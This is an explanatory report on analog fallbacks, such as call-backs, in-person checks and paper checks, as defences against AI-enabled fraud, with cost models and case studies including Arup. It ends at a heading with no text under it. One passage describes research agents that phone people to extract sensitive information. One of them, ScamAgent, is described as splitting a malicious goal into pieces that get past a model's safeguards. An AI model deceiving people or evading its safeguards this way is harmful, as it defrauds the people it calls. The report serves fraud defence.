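# Analog fallbacks against AI-enabled fraud: call-backs, in-person checks, paper ballots and supervised exams

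## What an analog fallback is and which frauds it is meant to stop

An analog fallback is a procedure that moves a decisive step to a physical place or object, or to a separately established channel, so that digital forgery alone cannot complete that step. For example, a clerk who gets new bank details by email calls the supplier on the number already on file before paying. A benefits applicant shows a passport in person, a voter marks a paper ballot that officials keep, and a student writes an essay in a supervised hall. In each case, most of the rest of the process can stay online.

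These practices are not new, but it has become easier to fake the evidence people rely on when they deal with each other remotely, such as a familiar voice, a face on a screen, a photographed document or a page of competent prose. A deepfake is audio, video or an image generated or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as making calls, sending emails and buying things, with little supervision.

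Most of the frauds these procedures target involve some form of impersonation. In authorized payment fraud, someone posing as an executive, a relative or a bank persuades the account holder to send money. Other fraudsters open accounts or claim benefits in another person's name, and exam candidates submit AI-generated answers as their own. Elections face a related problem that doesn't require an impostor. Voting software can miscount, through a fault or tampering, and leave no record to check. Fallbacks do much less against lies about anything other than identity or authorship. For example, an investor whom a scammer has persuaded to use a fake trading platform will confirm the payment whichever number the bank calls.

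### Where the label stops

An analog fallback has to work even when the digital system is running normally but delivering a forgery. A backup is for outages, as when shops take cash because the card network is down or polling places keep printed voter lists (paper poll books) in case the tablets freeze. The same cash drawer or printed list might do both jobs, but a fallback needs stricter checks than a backup used for an afternoon, because an attacker will ask for whichever route is laxer.

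An analog fallback also doesn't mean moving everything back to paper. A mailed form is easy to forge, and handling an entire benefits claim on paper adds cost at every step, including steps that nobody attacks.

The most damaging mistake is to confuse an analog fallback with a human reviewer inside a digital process. A bank employee who compares an applicant's selfie video with a scanned driving licence sees only what the applicant's device sent, which may be a forgery. Having a person in charge of the payment from start to finish did not protect the engineering firm Arup in 2024, when a finance employee authorized a $25 million transfer after a video call in which, according to *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026), every other participant was synthetic.

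"Analog" is a loose term, since call-backs run over digital phone networks, scanners count most paper ballots, and many supervised exams take place on computers. A call-back is useful even over a digital network because the clerk takes the number from a record that predates the fraud, and breaking into an email account does not let an attacker answer that phone.

Analog fallbacks rely on four properties, and most combine two or more of them. An independent channel is a second route of communication that an attacker does not control just by controlling the first, as when a daughter hangs up on a panicked call that seems to be from her father and rings his usual number. Physical presence requires a person to be in one place at one time, as when a courier hands over a parcel only to someone at the door with an identity card. A durable record is an object that software cannot secretly alter afterwards,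 such as a signed paper receipt. Supervised performance means that an examiner watches a person do the task being tested, as in a driving test.

Security specialists use the term out-of-band verification for checking a request through an independent channel. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) describes it as a rule that a request arriving on one medium must be confirmed on another, for example by a call to a pre-registered number or a meeting in person, so that an attacker has to compromise both at once. Private individuals get much the same advice. Viggo Tellefsen Wivestad of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, quoted in Biometric Update's *Putting numbers and weighing answers to the deepfake fraud dilemma*, points out that a fraudster normally has to start the contact. Anyone in doubt can therefore end the conversation and get in touch through the usual channel, or meet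 face to face.

### Proofing, authentication and the two ways to be wrong

Identity proofing establishes who a person is for the first time, such as when they open a bank account, usually from documents and a face comparison. Authentication checks that someone is the same person who enrolled earlier, such as when they log in. A call-back can help only with authentication because it needs a number already on file. It can protect an existing customer's payments, but it is no help when a stranger opens an account and supplies the number. The main analog option for checking a stranger is to have them appear in person with a document.

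Any such check can let an impostor through (false acceptance) or turn away the genuine person (false rejection). Most systems have a threshold, and a stricter one stops more impostors but also more honest customers. How well a given threshold works depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases, before any check, that are fraudulent. Where fraud is rare, even a small false rejection rate can mean that most of the people the system stops are honest.

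### What forgers can now do

Remote identity proofing assumes that the camera shows a real person, live. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tests that assumption with two programs that swap faces in real time. The researchers fed the altered video into the session through a virtual camera, which is software that a computer treats as an ordinary webcam, so the attack did not require breaking into a server. In 108 live sessions, with six participants and 24 impersonated identities, the system asked for random gestures such as turning the head or covering part of the face. Some gestures helped detection more than others, and in some cases a gesture added little or nothing.

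Cloning a voice takes even less effort. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers from recordings of just two spoken responses per person. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

An agent can also hold the conversation without a human caller. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes two research systems that do this. ViKing, by Figueiredo and colleagues, connects a language model to speech synthesis and a telephone line, and in controlled experiments it extracted sensitive information from people at substantial rates. ScamAgent, by Badhe, keeps track of what the target has said over many turns and breaks a malicious goal into pieces that get past a model's safeguards.

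### How well people recognize fakes

Much of the case for analog fallbacks is that people cannot reliably hear or see the difference between real and fake. Barrington and colleagues played their voice clones to 604 listeners in two experiments. In one, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that AI might be involved. They said a clone and its original were the same person about 80 percent of the time. When the clips came from two similar-sounding strangers, the typical participant answered "same person" only 11 percent of the time. In the other experiment, 300 people heard single clips, half of them cloned, and labeled each one real or AI-generated. They correctly labeled about 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, while guessing would get 50 percent right.

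In a newer experiment, listeners performed even closer to chance. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, had 172 people aged 18 to 30 judge 40 faces and 40 voices, half of each synthetic. They classified 65.5 percent of the faces correctly but only 54 percent of the voices, and their confidence barely predicted whether they had judged a voice correctly. People who were better at judging faces were not reliably better at judging voices.

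The voices in that experiment came from *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), so the two results are not fully independent. In one of that paper's own experiments, 50 listeners labelled the clones human 58 percent of the time and the real speakers 62 percent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Listeners were much better at recognising generic AI voices, which imitate nobody in particular. This is a problem for fraud prevention because clones are the voices that matter most in family emergency scams and fake calls from the boss.

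Bhatti and colleagues, unusually, used scam scripts, read by AI voices and by human speakers. Their participants got 37.5 percent right, worse than a coin toss. The exact figure means little with only 22 participants and 16 clips, but it agrees with the larger studies that people are bad at recognizing AI voices by ear.

All these numbers may overstate how well people detect synthetic voices. The participants who labelled voices as real or synthetic knew that some were fake, unlike a parent who picks up the phone at night. The clones that Lavan's team made, and Ivory's team reused, date from 2024, and newer ones may be more convincing. But the clips were also short, which may have made the task harder. Clips averaged about five seconds in the study by Barrington and colleagues, who found longer and unscripted speech easier to judge. The researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking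 with open-ended questions, but this advice rests partly on a follow-up with 30 listeners, and a capable conversational agent may well defeat it.

Results for video are more mixed. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which human accuracy on deepfake videos ranged from 58 to 89 percent, depending heavily on the quality of the fakes.

Training helps people spot AI-generated faces. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, taught people to look for specific flaws, such as oddly shaped teeth or hair that merges into skin, in images from five generators. Accuracy among their 524 participants rose in most conditions, and a test of 342 of them five months later showed no significant decline. The newest generators were not always the hardest to spot. The evidence is less encouraging for voices, which are all a payment clerk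 has to go on during a phone call. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not make their judgments more accurate.

### How well software recognizes fakes

Detection software would be cheaper than analog fallbacks if it worked on the material people actually encounter. Researchers usually score it by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

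*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media and of a free checking service flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Open-source detectors that had been nearly perfect on academic test sets did badly on this collection. Their AUC dropped by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images; one audio detector fell from 1.00 to 0.43. The best commercial products did better, with accuracy of 78 percent on video, 89 percent on audio and 82 percent on images, but none reached the 90 percent that the researchers took as the minimum for trained human analysts.

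People tended to submit items that they could not settle themselves, which makes the test harder than everyday traffic. But the 89 percent is probably too high, because when sources could not settle an audio clip, the labellers marked it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Later work has narrowed some of the gap. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, retuned one of the simple open-source methods and reached 81 percent accuracy on the images, matching the best commercial tool. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors in September 2025 on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents. The best commercial tool in this test classified 93.5 percent of the images correctly. On video, all three commercial tools tested were less accurate than simply labeling every video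 fake, and one labeled 66 percent of the fake videos as real. Several vendors advertised accuracy above 98 or 99 percent, while four of the tested tools scored below 65 percent on images.

The most useful figures for choosing a threshold come from a vendor's test of its own product. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested their company BitMind's detector on the videos from Deepfake-Eval-2024. Its AUC was 0.822, above the best commercial score in the original test. When set to flag only 1 percent of genuine videos as fake, it caught 23.6 percent of the fakes.

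Suppose a bank used that setting on 10,000 video calls, 100 of them fraudulent, and the calls resembled the test clips. The software would stop about 24 impostors and admit the other 76. It would also flag 99 genuine customers, so four in five of its alarms would be wrong. At the default threshold it would catch 58 impostors but flag some 1,360 genuine customers. With error rates like these, a bank might want a different kind of check for the cases that matter, instead of a better setting.

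BitMind responds by constantly retraining its detectors, an approach with some merit. Successive versions of its video detector improved from 0.864 to 0.936 on clips from recent generators, and the April 2026 version flagged 80 percent of about 17,000 synthetic videos made more than two months after its release. That test included no genuine footage, however, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate.

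Little research on detection focuses on live calls. Of the 389 papers on detection methods that Raza classified, 71 percent dealt with face-swap and talking-head video of public figures, and none had real-time detection on a live call or stream as its main subject. Raza's search covered security conferences poorly, so some such papers probably exist. Even so, most of the research is on footage that someone can take time to examine, which a clerk cannot do during a call.

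### How common these attacks are

Industry counts of "deepfake attacks" come mostly from companies that sell protection against them. Yoti, an identity-checking firm, told Biometric Update that deepfakes and injection attacks (fake video fed straight into the software, for example through a virtual camera) featured in 3.9 percent of age and identity checks, up from 1.6 percent in 2023. It also reported more than 6,000 attacks a day in January 2025 and 5 million checks a week. Six thousand attacks a day is under 1 percent of that volume, so the 3.9 percent figure presumably has a different denominator.

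Sumsub, another vendor, is the source of the widely repeated claim of a tenfold rise between 2022 and 2023, which Xavier cites. The introduction to *Deepfake-Eval-2024* also cites Sumsub for a fourfold rise the year after. Vendors see traffic that nobody else sees, but their counts grow when they win customers or improve their detectors, as well as when fraud grows, and outsiders cannot separate these causes.

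The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 listed 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about 4 percent of the $20.877 billion in reported losses from all internet crime, a total given in SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. They cover complaints that referenced AI, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* explains, and victims who did not realize that a voice was cloned have no reason to mention AI.

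Investment scams made up $632 million of the $893 million in the same report. In many of them the customer wants to send the money and would confirm the payment on a call-back to the right number, so the call-back would not stop the fraud.

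## Why a physical step can make automated fraud unprofitable

An analog fallback can be useful even if some impostors get past it, because most fraud is a business and has to cover its costs. AI lowers the cost of each attempt, and bulk fraud depends on that low cost because nearly every attempt fails. A physical step, such as a visit to a bank branch, adds a cost and a risk of arrest that AI does not lower, so requiring one should drive out bulk fraud.

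The claim that a physical step makes automated fraud unprofitable is mostly right for thefts of a few thousand dollars but wrong for multimillion-dollar thefts. Even small-scale fraud can survive if fraudsters find a way around the step. Paper checks are an awkward case because they are physical but still attract more fraud than any other payment method US companies use.

### Scalable and targeted attacks

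This argument relies on a distinction that Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research drew in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) between scalable attacks, whose cost barely depends on how many people they reach, and targeted attacks, which take separate effort for each victim. Phishing, which uses mass emails to trick people into giving up passwords or money, is the standard scalable attack. Once the infrastructure is in place, sending 10 million messages costs hardly more than sending 5 million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's talk.

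Targeted attackers reach few people, so they need victims worth far more than average. Such victims exist because wealth is concentrated, but by Herley's account fewer than 2 percent of Americans had above-average wealth, so a targeted attacker ignores nearly everyone. He used this to explain why most people online escaped harm despite neglecting basic precautions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth.

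In a later paper, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why fraudsters tell such implausible stories. The first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence, and the fraudster loses money on anyone who corresponds for weeks and then backs out. An absurd story puts off skeptics before the fraudster spends anything on corresponding with them. Herley showed that pursuing everyone pays only if the share of people who will eventually hand over money exceeds C/(G + C), where C is the cost of an attempt and G is the net gain from a success. If 1 percent of people would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost.

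Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied this reasoning to language models. Scams had been limited by the labor of persuading people who replied, and a chatbot can do that labor in thousands of conversations at once. Suppose a successful scam nets $5,000. If each conversation costs $20 of someone's time, the scammer needs about one paying victim in every 250 people he talks to in order to break even. If it costs 50 cents, he needs only one in 10,000, so he can still profit with a more believable story.

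Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue more generally that attackers used to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the attack to each, and that language models let them do both. They thought their own demonstration attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but expected that to change soon because the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 in three years.

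### What an attempt costs now

Personalized phishing emails already cost almost nothing to produce. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one message from a target's social media posts at $0.002 to $0.004. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues spent about four cents per message, including automated research on the recipient. The same work took them about 34 minutes by hand.

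The researchers then sent emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. Fully automated messages got 54 percent of recipients to click a link, as did messages written by human experts, while ordinary spam got 12 percent. To estimate revenue, the researchers assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to one, a conversion rate borrowed from legitimate marketing. On those assumptions, an automated email brings in about $1.72, costs five cents and takes a minute of the sender's time. A fraudster who values his time at US wages would make about $66 an hour sending automated emails and lose $31 an hour writing expert emails himself.

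The researchers estimate that building the tool also costs about $16,000, so in their middle scenario a fraudster paid at Russian wages needs about 10,000 targets to break even. The groups were small, and the researchers think their profit estimates are too high because they left out the time it takes to turn a click into cash. The gap between automated and manual fraud is probably much larger than these errors.

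Phone fraud used to need a human caller for every victim. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that their automated calling system, ViKing, cost between $0.50 and $1.16 for each person who gave up sensitive information. Their volunteers were playing employees of a fictitious company and had nothing to lose, so deceiving real victims would cost more.

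Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, tested 14 voice agents on a legitimate task, handling difficult calls to a utility's billing line. The agents cost between 5 and 63 cents per call, before phone charges and hosting, and the best one completed only 45 percent of the calls. That failure rate would be unacceptable to a utility, but a fraudster can tolerate it because a failed call costs him well under a dollar.

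### The expected profit of an attempt

A short formula puts the whole argument together:

expected profit per attempt = pV − c − qL

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is the amount stolen, c is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance of arrest and L is the penalty for arrest, expressed in money. The first two terms restate Herley's model. He leaves out arrest because he assumes that internet attackers run a negligible risk of it, but a physical step brings that risk back.

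The figures below are assumptions chosen to show the mechanism, although the 50-cent call is within the range that Meyer and colleagues measured.

| Attempt | p | V | c | qL | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice call | 0.1% | $5,000 | $0.50 | none | $4.50 |
| Required visit, small account | 2% | $5,000 | $200 | none | −$100 |
| Required visit, large account | 2% | $5 million | $200 | none | $99,800 |
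| Same visit with a risk of arrest | 2% | $5 million | $200 | 10% × $100,000 | $89,800 |

The call succeeds once in 1,000 attempts but earns $4.50 on average after costs, so 100,000 calls would bring in about $450,000. If the bank releases money only to someone who appears at a branch with identification, the fraudster has to send a person with a forged document, which might cost $200. Even if that person is 20 times as likely to succeed as the caller, each visit loses $100 on average, not counting the risk of arrest.

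Cheaper AI does not change that result. Carlini and colleagues write that "humans do not get cheaper over time, language models do." If the cost of a call falls to five cents, its expected profit rises to $4.95, but the visit still loses $100.

In Herley's model, fraud also falls faster than costs rise. The attacker scores potential victims and pursues only those above a cutoff. When attempts become more expensive, the cutoff rises, and many people who would have paid fall below it. In one of his examples, one person in 100,000 is a real victim, a success earns 100 times the cost of an attempt, and the attacker ranks a victim above a non-victim 90 percent of the time. A tenfold rise in cost would then cut the number of victims by a factor of roughly 100. An attacker who is better at picking victims would lose fewer of them, and automated research might help with that. Herley counters that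 learning to recognize rare victims takes many examples of them, which attackers don't have.

### Why the risk of arrest matters more than the cost

The $100 loss assumes a 2 percent success rate. At 4 percent the visit breaks even, and above that it makes money. Fraudsters can raise the rate by using cheap calls to decide where to send people.

Suppose that one call in 1,000 gets enough personal information out of a customer to give an impostor a 20 percent chance of succeeding at the branch. For each such customer, the fraudster spends $500 on calls and $200 on one visit and expects to steal $1,000, for a profit of $300. The physical step has made him choose his victims more carefully, but the fraud is still profitable.

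Even a small chance of arrest can make fraud unprofitable. A scheme that would otherwise earn $300 loses $700 on average if it carries a 1 percent chance of arrest and a penalty worth $100,000. An in-person visit is therefore a much stronger barrier if the branch keeps camera footage, examines the document and calls the police than if a clerk glances at a card and sends a suspicious visitor away.

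However, the person who takes the risk need not be the person who planned the fraud. Herley points out that fraudsters can steal passwords by the million but still have to recruit and manage money mules, people who receive or move stolen money for someone else, knowingly or not. A fraudster overseas can pay a mule to go to the branch instead of risking arrest himself, and the fee may be low if the mule does not understand the job. Cashing out has limited online crime because each mule has to be found, instructed and paid. This cost could fall, particularly if AI agents take over the hiring.

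### Large thefts survive

With $5 million at stake, the visit in the table earns almost $90,000 on average, even with a one-in-ten chance of arrest. On the same assumptions about arrest, the smallest theft worth attempting is $510,000, compared with $10,000 if there is no risk of arrest. A physical step therefore makes it unprofitable to attack accounts below a certain value, but accounts well above that value need a check that impostors almost always fail. For a $5 million account, the success rate would have to be below about 1 in 490 to make the visit unprofitable.

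Large targeted fraud was possible before AI became cheap. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 case in the United Arab Emirates in which fraudsters cloned the voice of an executive a bank manager had spoken to before, and convinced the manager to approve transfers of $35 million. It also cites a Europol report of criminals willing to pay $16,000 for custom deepfakes. That is far too much to spend on defrauding an ordinary customer, but against a $5 million target it pays off on average if the attempt has better than about a 1-in-300 chance of success.

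British figures fit the idea that extra friction removes small frauds first. In 2024 the number of authorized payment frauds fell by 20 percent, while losses fell by only 2 percent, to just over £450 million, so the average loss per case rose by about a fifth. But the banks had invested in monitoring and interrupting suspicious payments, neither of which is a physical step, and one year of totals is not enough to establish what caused the change.

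For large payments, the benefit of a delay may exceed its cost. Jagtiani and colleagues report that deepfake frauds often run from first contact to transfer in under 90 minutes, and some in 10 to 30. Requiring a meeting the next morning gives the real executive time to notice the fraud. In the formula, the delay lowers p.

### Fraud moves to the path without the step

A fraudster compares all the ways into an account and takes the most profitable one. If a bank requires a visit to open an account but lets callers change the address and phone number on an existing one, the fraudster can still use the $4.50 call. The visit then inconveniences honest customers without raising the fraudster's costs.

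The same can happen between institutions. Herley mentions a model by Jens Grossklags and colleagues in which the attacker breaks into only the target with the weakest protection. If attackers always behaved this way, each bank that added a step would just push its fraud onto other banks.

Herley's own model gives more reason for hope, because even the least protected people can escape if there are too few of them to cover the cost of the attack. Suppose nine accounts in ten have a step that defeats the cloned-voice call, and callers cannot tell which ones do. The success rate falls from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent, the average takings fall to 50 cents a call, and the call only breaks even. If more than nine in ten accounts have the step, the calls lose money, so customers without it are protected too.

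That protection is fragile. If calls fall to five cents, the break-even point moves to 99 accounts in 100. Fraudsters can also often find out which bank lacks the step by opening an account or reading its website, and then call only that bank's customers. An industry-wide rule would protect customers better than scattered adoption, especially if it also covered the phone line and the website.

### Paper checks

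The Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2026) suggests that being physical, and often signed by hand, is not enough to protect checks from fraud. The association surveyed 465 practitioners in January 2026, and 58 percent said their organizations had faced attempted or actual check fraud in 2025, compared with 30 percent for ACH debits (electronic withdrawals that the payee initiates) and 25 percent for wire transfers. Among organizations that had experienced payments fraud, 7 percent reported a deepfake attempt.

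These figures are shares of companies, so they do not measure how risky a single check is. More than 87 percent of the organizations use checks, which gives thieves plenty of opportunities. Check fraud has declined in the survey over the past decade, probably because companies write fewer checks, but it remains well ahead of fraud involving any other payment method.

A mailed check is a physical object, but it doesn't require anyone to appear in person. A thief can take the envelope, change the payee or the amount, and deposit the check or have someone else do it, without ever meeting the account holder or impersonating her. The paying bank sees a check that really came from its customer, often with a genuine signature, and the customer may not notice until she reads her statement or the intended recipient asks for the money.

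hashmag.gr's *Εξακολουθείτε να στέλνετε επιταγές;* (2026), a Greek article whose title means "Are you still sending checks?", describes what can follow. Joan Atchinson, a 63-year-old retiree in Washington, lost several thousand dollars when someone intercepted and altered a check that she had mailed the year before. After months of trying, she had recovered nothing from either of the two banks involved.

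In the formula's terms, stealing a check costs little, has a decent chance of success and carries little risk of arrest at the moment of theft. The amounts are also growing. In the Palm Beach Post article *Still sending checks in the mail?* (de Visé, 2026), Scott Anchin of the Independent Community Bankers of America says thieves now expect a mailed check to be worth closer to $10,000 than $10. The article also cites federal data showing that Americans lost more to check fraud in 2025 than to debit card or gift card scams.

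Businesses can partly fix the weakness with positive pay, a service in which a company sends its bank a list of the checks it has issued and the bank questions any check it receives that doesn't match the list. This gives the bank a way to verify a check that doesn't depend on the paper itself.

The US government has instead decided to stop using checks. Executive Order 14247, published in March (Federal Register, 2025), states that Treasury checks are 16 times as likely as electronic transfers to be reported lost or stolen, returned as undeliverable, or altered. That ratio includes ordinary postal failures, so it overstates the difference in fraud. The order also states that the infrastructure for handling paper cost more than $657 million in the 2024 fiscal year. It set a September 30, 2025 deadline for making federal payments electronic, according to Nacha (2025), which governs the ACH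 network and supported the change.

A year after the deadline, Social Security had not finished phasing out paper checks. CPA Practice Advisor's *Social Security is Phasing Out Paper Checks* (2026), published in September, still advised people who received benefits by mail to prepare. Companies are in less of a hurry to give up checks. Businesses still pay each other $15 trillion a year by check, according to PYMNTS's *Why B2B Checks Still Move $15 Trillion a Year* (2026). In the Association for Financial Professionals' survey, 72 percent planned to keep using checks for the foreseeable future, often because their suppliers insist on them.

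A company that gives up checks no longer has to worry about mail theft, but it relies more on having the right bank details for everyone it pays. In the same survey, 74 percent of organizations had faced business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a supplier or an executive and asks to change the payment instructions.

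## Calling back on a number already on file

Call-back verification is a defense against forged payment instructions. Whoever receives the request ends that contact and calls a number that was already on file. The check takes a few minutes, needs no special equipment, and works no matter how convincing the forgery is.

The reasoning behind call-backs is stronger than the evidence on how well they work. In the best-known deepfake thefts, employees seem to have checked too late or not at all, so the cases mostly show what happens without a timely call-back.

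### What makes a channel independent

A message through a second medium is not by itself independent confirmation of the first, because the same attacker may have sent both. One fraudster can email an employee, phone them and message them on WhatsApp. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *From simple scams to sophisticated multichannel attacks*, advice to banks from June 2026, warns that criminals now combine channels in this way, and that some follow up with a "verification" call from a spoofed number.

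Spoofing changes the number shown on the recipient's screen but does not redirect outgoing calls. An employee who hangs up and dials the chief executive's real number therefore reaches the chief executive's phone, even if the fraudster's call displayed that same number.

A call-back differs from a second factor, which is extra evidence that someone logging in is the right user, such as a code sent to a phone. An attacker can trick the user into typing that code into a fake website or reading it out to a caller, and then has both factors. A second factor also does not help an employee judge whether an instruction came from the boss, because the employee in a deepfake fraud is an authorized user who passes every login check.

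A second approver also doesn't guarantee an independent check. If two managers sit through the same fake video meeting, or one approves because the other did, both approvals rest on the same evidence. The second approver adds protection by checking something the fraudster did not supply.

The security of a call-back comes from the number dialed, not from recognizing the voice, which matters because listeners usually mistake a cloned voice for the real one. If the call reaches the right phone, the right person normally answers, even if she sounds odd on a bad line. But a fraudster who has taken over the line may answer with a cloned voice, so a familiar voice does not confirm who is speaking.

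### A call-back from start to finish

Suppose a clerk at a manufacturer gets an email from a regular supplier, with new bank details and an invoice for $80,000.

The company first needs a rule for which types of request require a call, because a clerk who calls only when something feels wrong will miss convincing fakes. Sensible triggers are a new payee, changed bank details, a changed phone number and any payment an executive requests outside the normal process. A threshold based only on payment size is easy to evade by splitting the payment.

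The clerk then ends the contact. She can leave an email unanswered, but hanging up on someone who sounds like the managing director is much harder. U.S. Bank's *AI Fraud*, guidance for the bank's business customers, suggests that the employee say she will verify the request and get back in touch through official channels. A stock phrase helps because she can present the call-back as company policy, without implying that she doubts the caller.

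The employee then looks up the supplier's number. The most common mistake is to use the one in the email signature or on the new invoice, which connects her to the fraudster. A fraudster may also write a month earlier to say that the supplier's accounts department has moved and has a new phone number. If someone updates the record without checking, the number on file is the fraudster's by the time the request to change the bank details arrives. The company can prevent this by calling the old number to confirm any new one, and by waiting some weeks before using the new number for call-backs.

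When the clerk calls, she asks for a named contact and has that person state the account number and the amount. If she reads the details out and asks whether they are right, a busy contact may just say yes. The call-back fails if the attacker controls the line, for instance by persuading a mobile operator to move the number to a new SIM card (a SIM swap) or by setting up call forwarding. Each line has to be taken over separately, so this is worthwhile for attackers mainly when the sums are large. For large payments, the clerk can also call the supplier's switchboard, or someone can meet the supplier in person.

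A colleague should then personally check the request against the supplier record and the note of the call before approving the payment. Citi's *AI Deepfake* (2026), a guide for corporate clients, recommends that no individual have sole authority over payments and that urgent requests and new payees go through the same controls as everything else. It also warns that approval processes alone are usually not enough, because attackers use urgency and secrecy to obtain exceptions.

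Finally, the clerk logs the number she dialed, where she found it, the time of the call, whom she spoke to, and what that person confirmed. The approver can then see that she didn't use the number on the invoice, and the company has evidence if it and its bank later dispute who should bear a loss.

Official advice is mostly consistent with this procedure. Federal Reserve Financial Services recommends call-back verification, checking with a known contact and dual authorization, and the FBI's guidance on business email compromise tells companies to verify payment requests in person or by phone. However, Federal Reserve Financial Services lists email as well as phone for this verification, and U.S. Bank suggests a company email as an alternative to calling the executive. Email is a poor choice for confirming a request that involves money, because an intruder in the executive's mailbox can send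 the confirmation.

### When staff skip the call

The most likely failure is that nobody makes the call, and a company's log can hide how often this happens with fraudulent requests. Suppose a company handles 1,000 requests a year that require a call-back, and ten are fraudulent. Staff make the call for 98 percent of the ordinary requests. But the fraudulent ones all come with a demand for secrecy from someone who sounds like the boss, so staff call back on only six of the ten. The log then shows 976 calls for 1,000 requests, a rate of about 98 percent. If a call exposes the fraud 95 percent of the time, the company stops between five and six of the ten frauds on average.

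In this example, raising the calls' success rate from 95 to 100 percent stops less than one more fraud every three years, while getting staff to call back on nine of the ten requests stops nearly three more every year. Executives can help by telling staff in advance that they expect call-backs, and by reacting well when they get one. U.S. Bank also recommends simulated suspicious calls, which, unlike the log of routine calls, test how staff behave under pressure.

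The calls themselves are cheap. At ten minutes each, 1,000 of them take about 167 hours of staff time a year.

Those compliance rates are invented, because good data on how often real employees call back, and how often the call works, are scarce. In *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, Ashraf (2026) proposed a standard form for recording deepfake frauds, with fields for whether the victim tried to verify the request through another channel and why verification failed. So far Ashraf has filled it in for only one case, the theft from Arup. Ashraf also predicts that as call-backs spread, attackers will increasingly intercept them or answer them with cloned voices. That is plausible, but no data support it. It would also take attackers more work, and at present they can often succeed without interfering with anyone's phone line.

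### Arup, 2024

The fraud against Arup began with a phishing email about a confidential transaction, sent to an employee in Hong Kong and supposedly from the chief financial officer at the UK head office. The employee was suspicious at first, but then he joined a group video conference. Police told RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, that the other participants had looked like the real people. He then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five local bank accounts.

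According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, police believed the fraudsters had prepared in advance the meeting that convinced the employee, using public video and audio of the executive, so nobody on the screen could respond to him. The fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the rest of the instructions by instant message.

Nobody at Arup seems to have made a call-back before the money moved. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee discovered the fraud when he checked with the UK head office. That check was in effect a call-back, but he made it after the last transfer. The transfers averaged about $1.7 million each, so even a call made halfway through would have saved more than $10 million.

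Ashraf argues that the employee had little opportunity to verify, because interrupting a live meeting to check who was in it would have seemed unprofessional. That explains why he did nothing during the meeting, but afterwards he was handling text messages and could have called without interrupting anyone. Time zones may have been a bigger obstacle. In January, nine in the morning in London is five in the afternoon in Hong Kong, so a call-back rule would often have meant holding the payment until the end of the Hong Kong working day. A company that adopts the rule has to accept that delay, even for genuine, urgent requests.

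### The $35 million voice clone

Jagtiani and colleagues date this theft to 2021 and, like many press reports, describe the person deceived as a bank manager. The theft took place in January 2020 and became public in October 2021, through a request for evidence filed in a US court. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* quotes the filing, which identifies the person as "the Victim Company's branch manager". The article calls him the company's banker, but Dark Reading's *Deepfake Audio Scores $35M in Corporate Heist* (2021) treats him as an employee of the company, which is the more natural reading of the filing's wording.

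On January 15, 2020, the manager took a call that seemed to come from headquarters, in a voice that sounded like the director's. The caller said the company was about to acquire another business and that a lawyer named Martin Zelner would coordinate the deal. The manager then received emails that appeared to come from the director and Zelner, including a letter from the director authorizing Zelner to act. When Zelner asked for $35 million, the manager sent it to several accounts.

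The filing describes calls and emails to the manager, but none from him to check them. The voice, the emails and the letter supported one another, which probably felt like confirmation, but they all came from the same people. One call to the director on his usual number would very likely have ended the fraud, whichever institution the manager worked for.

### Ferrari, 2024

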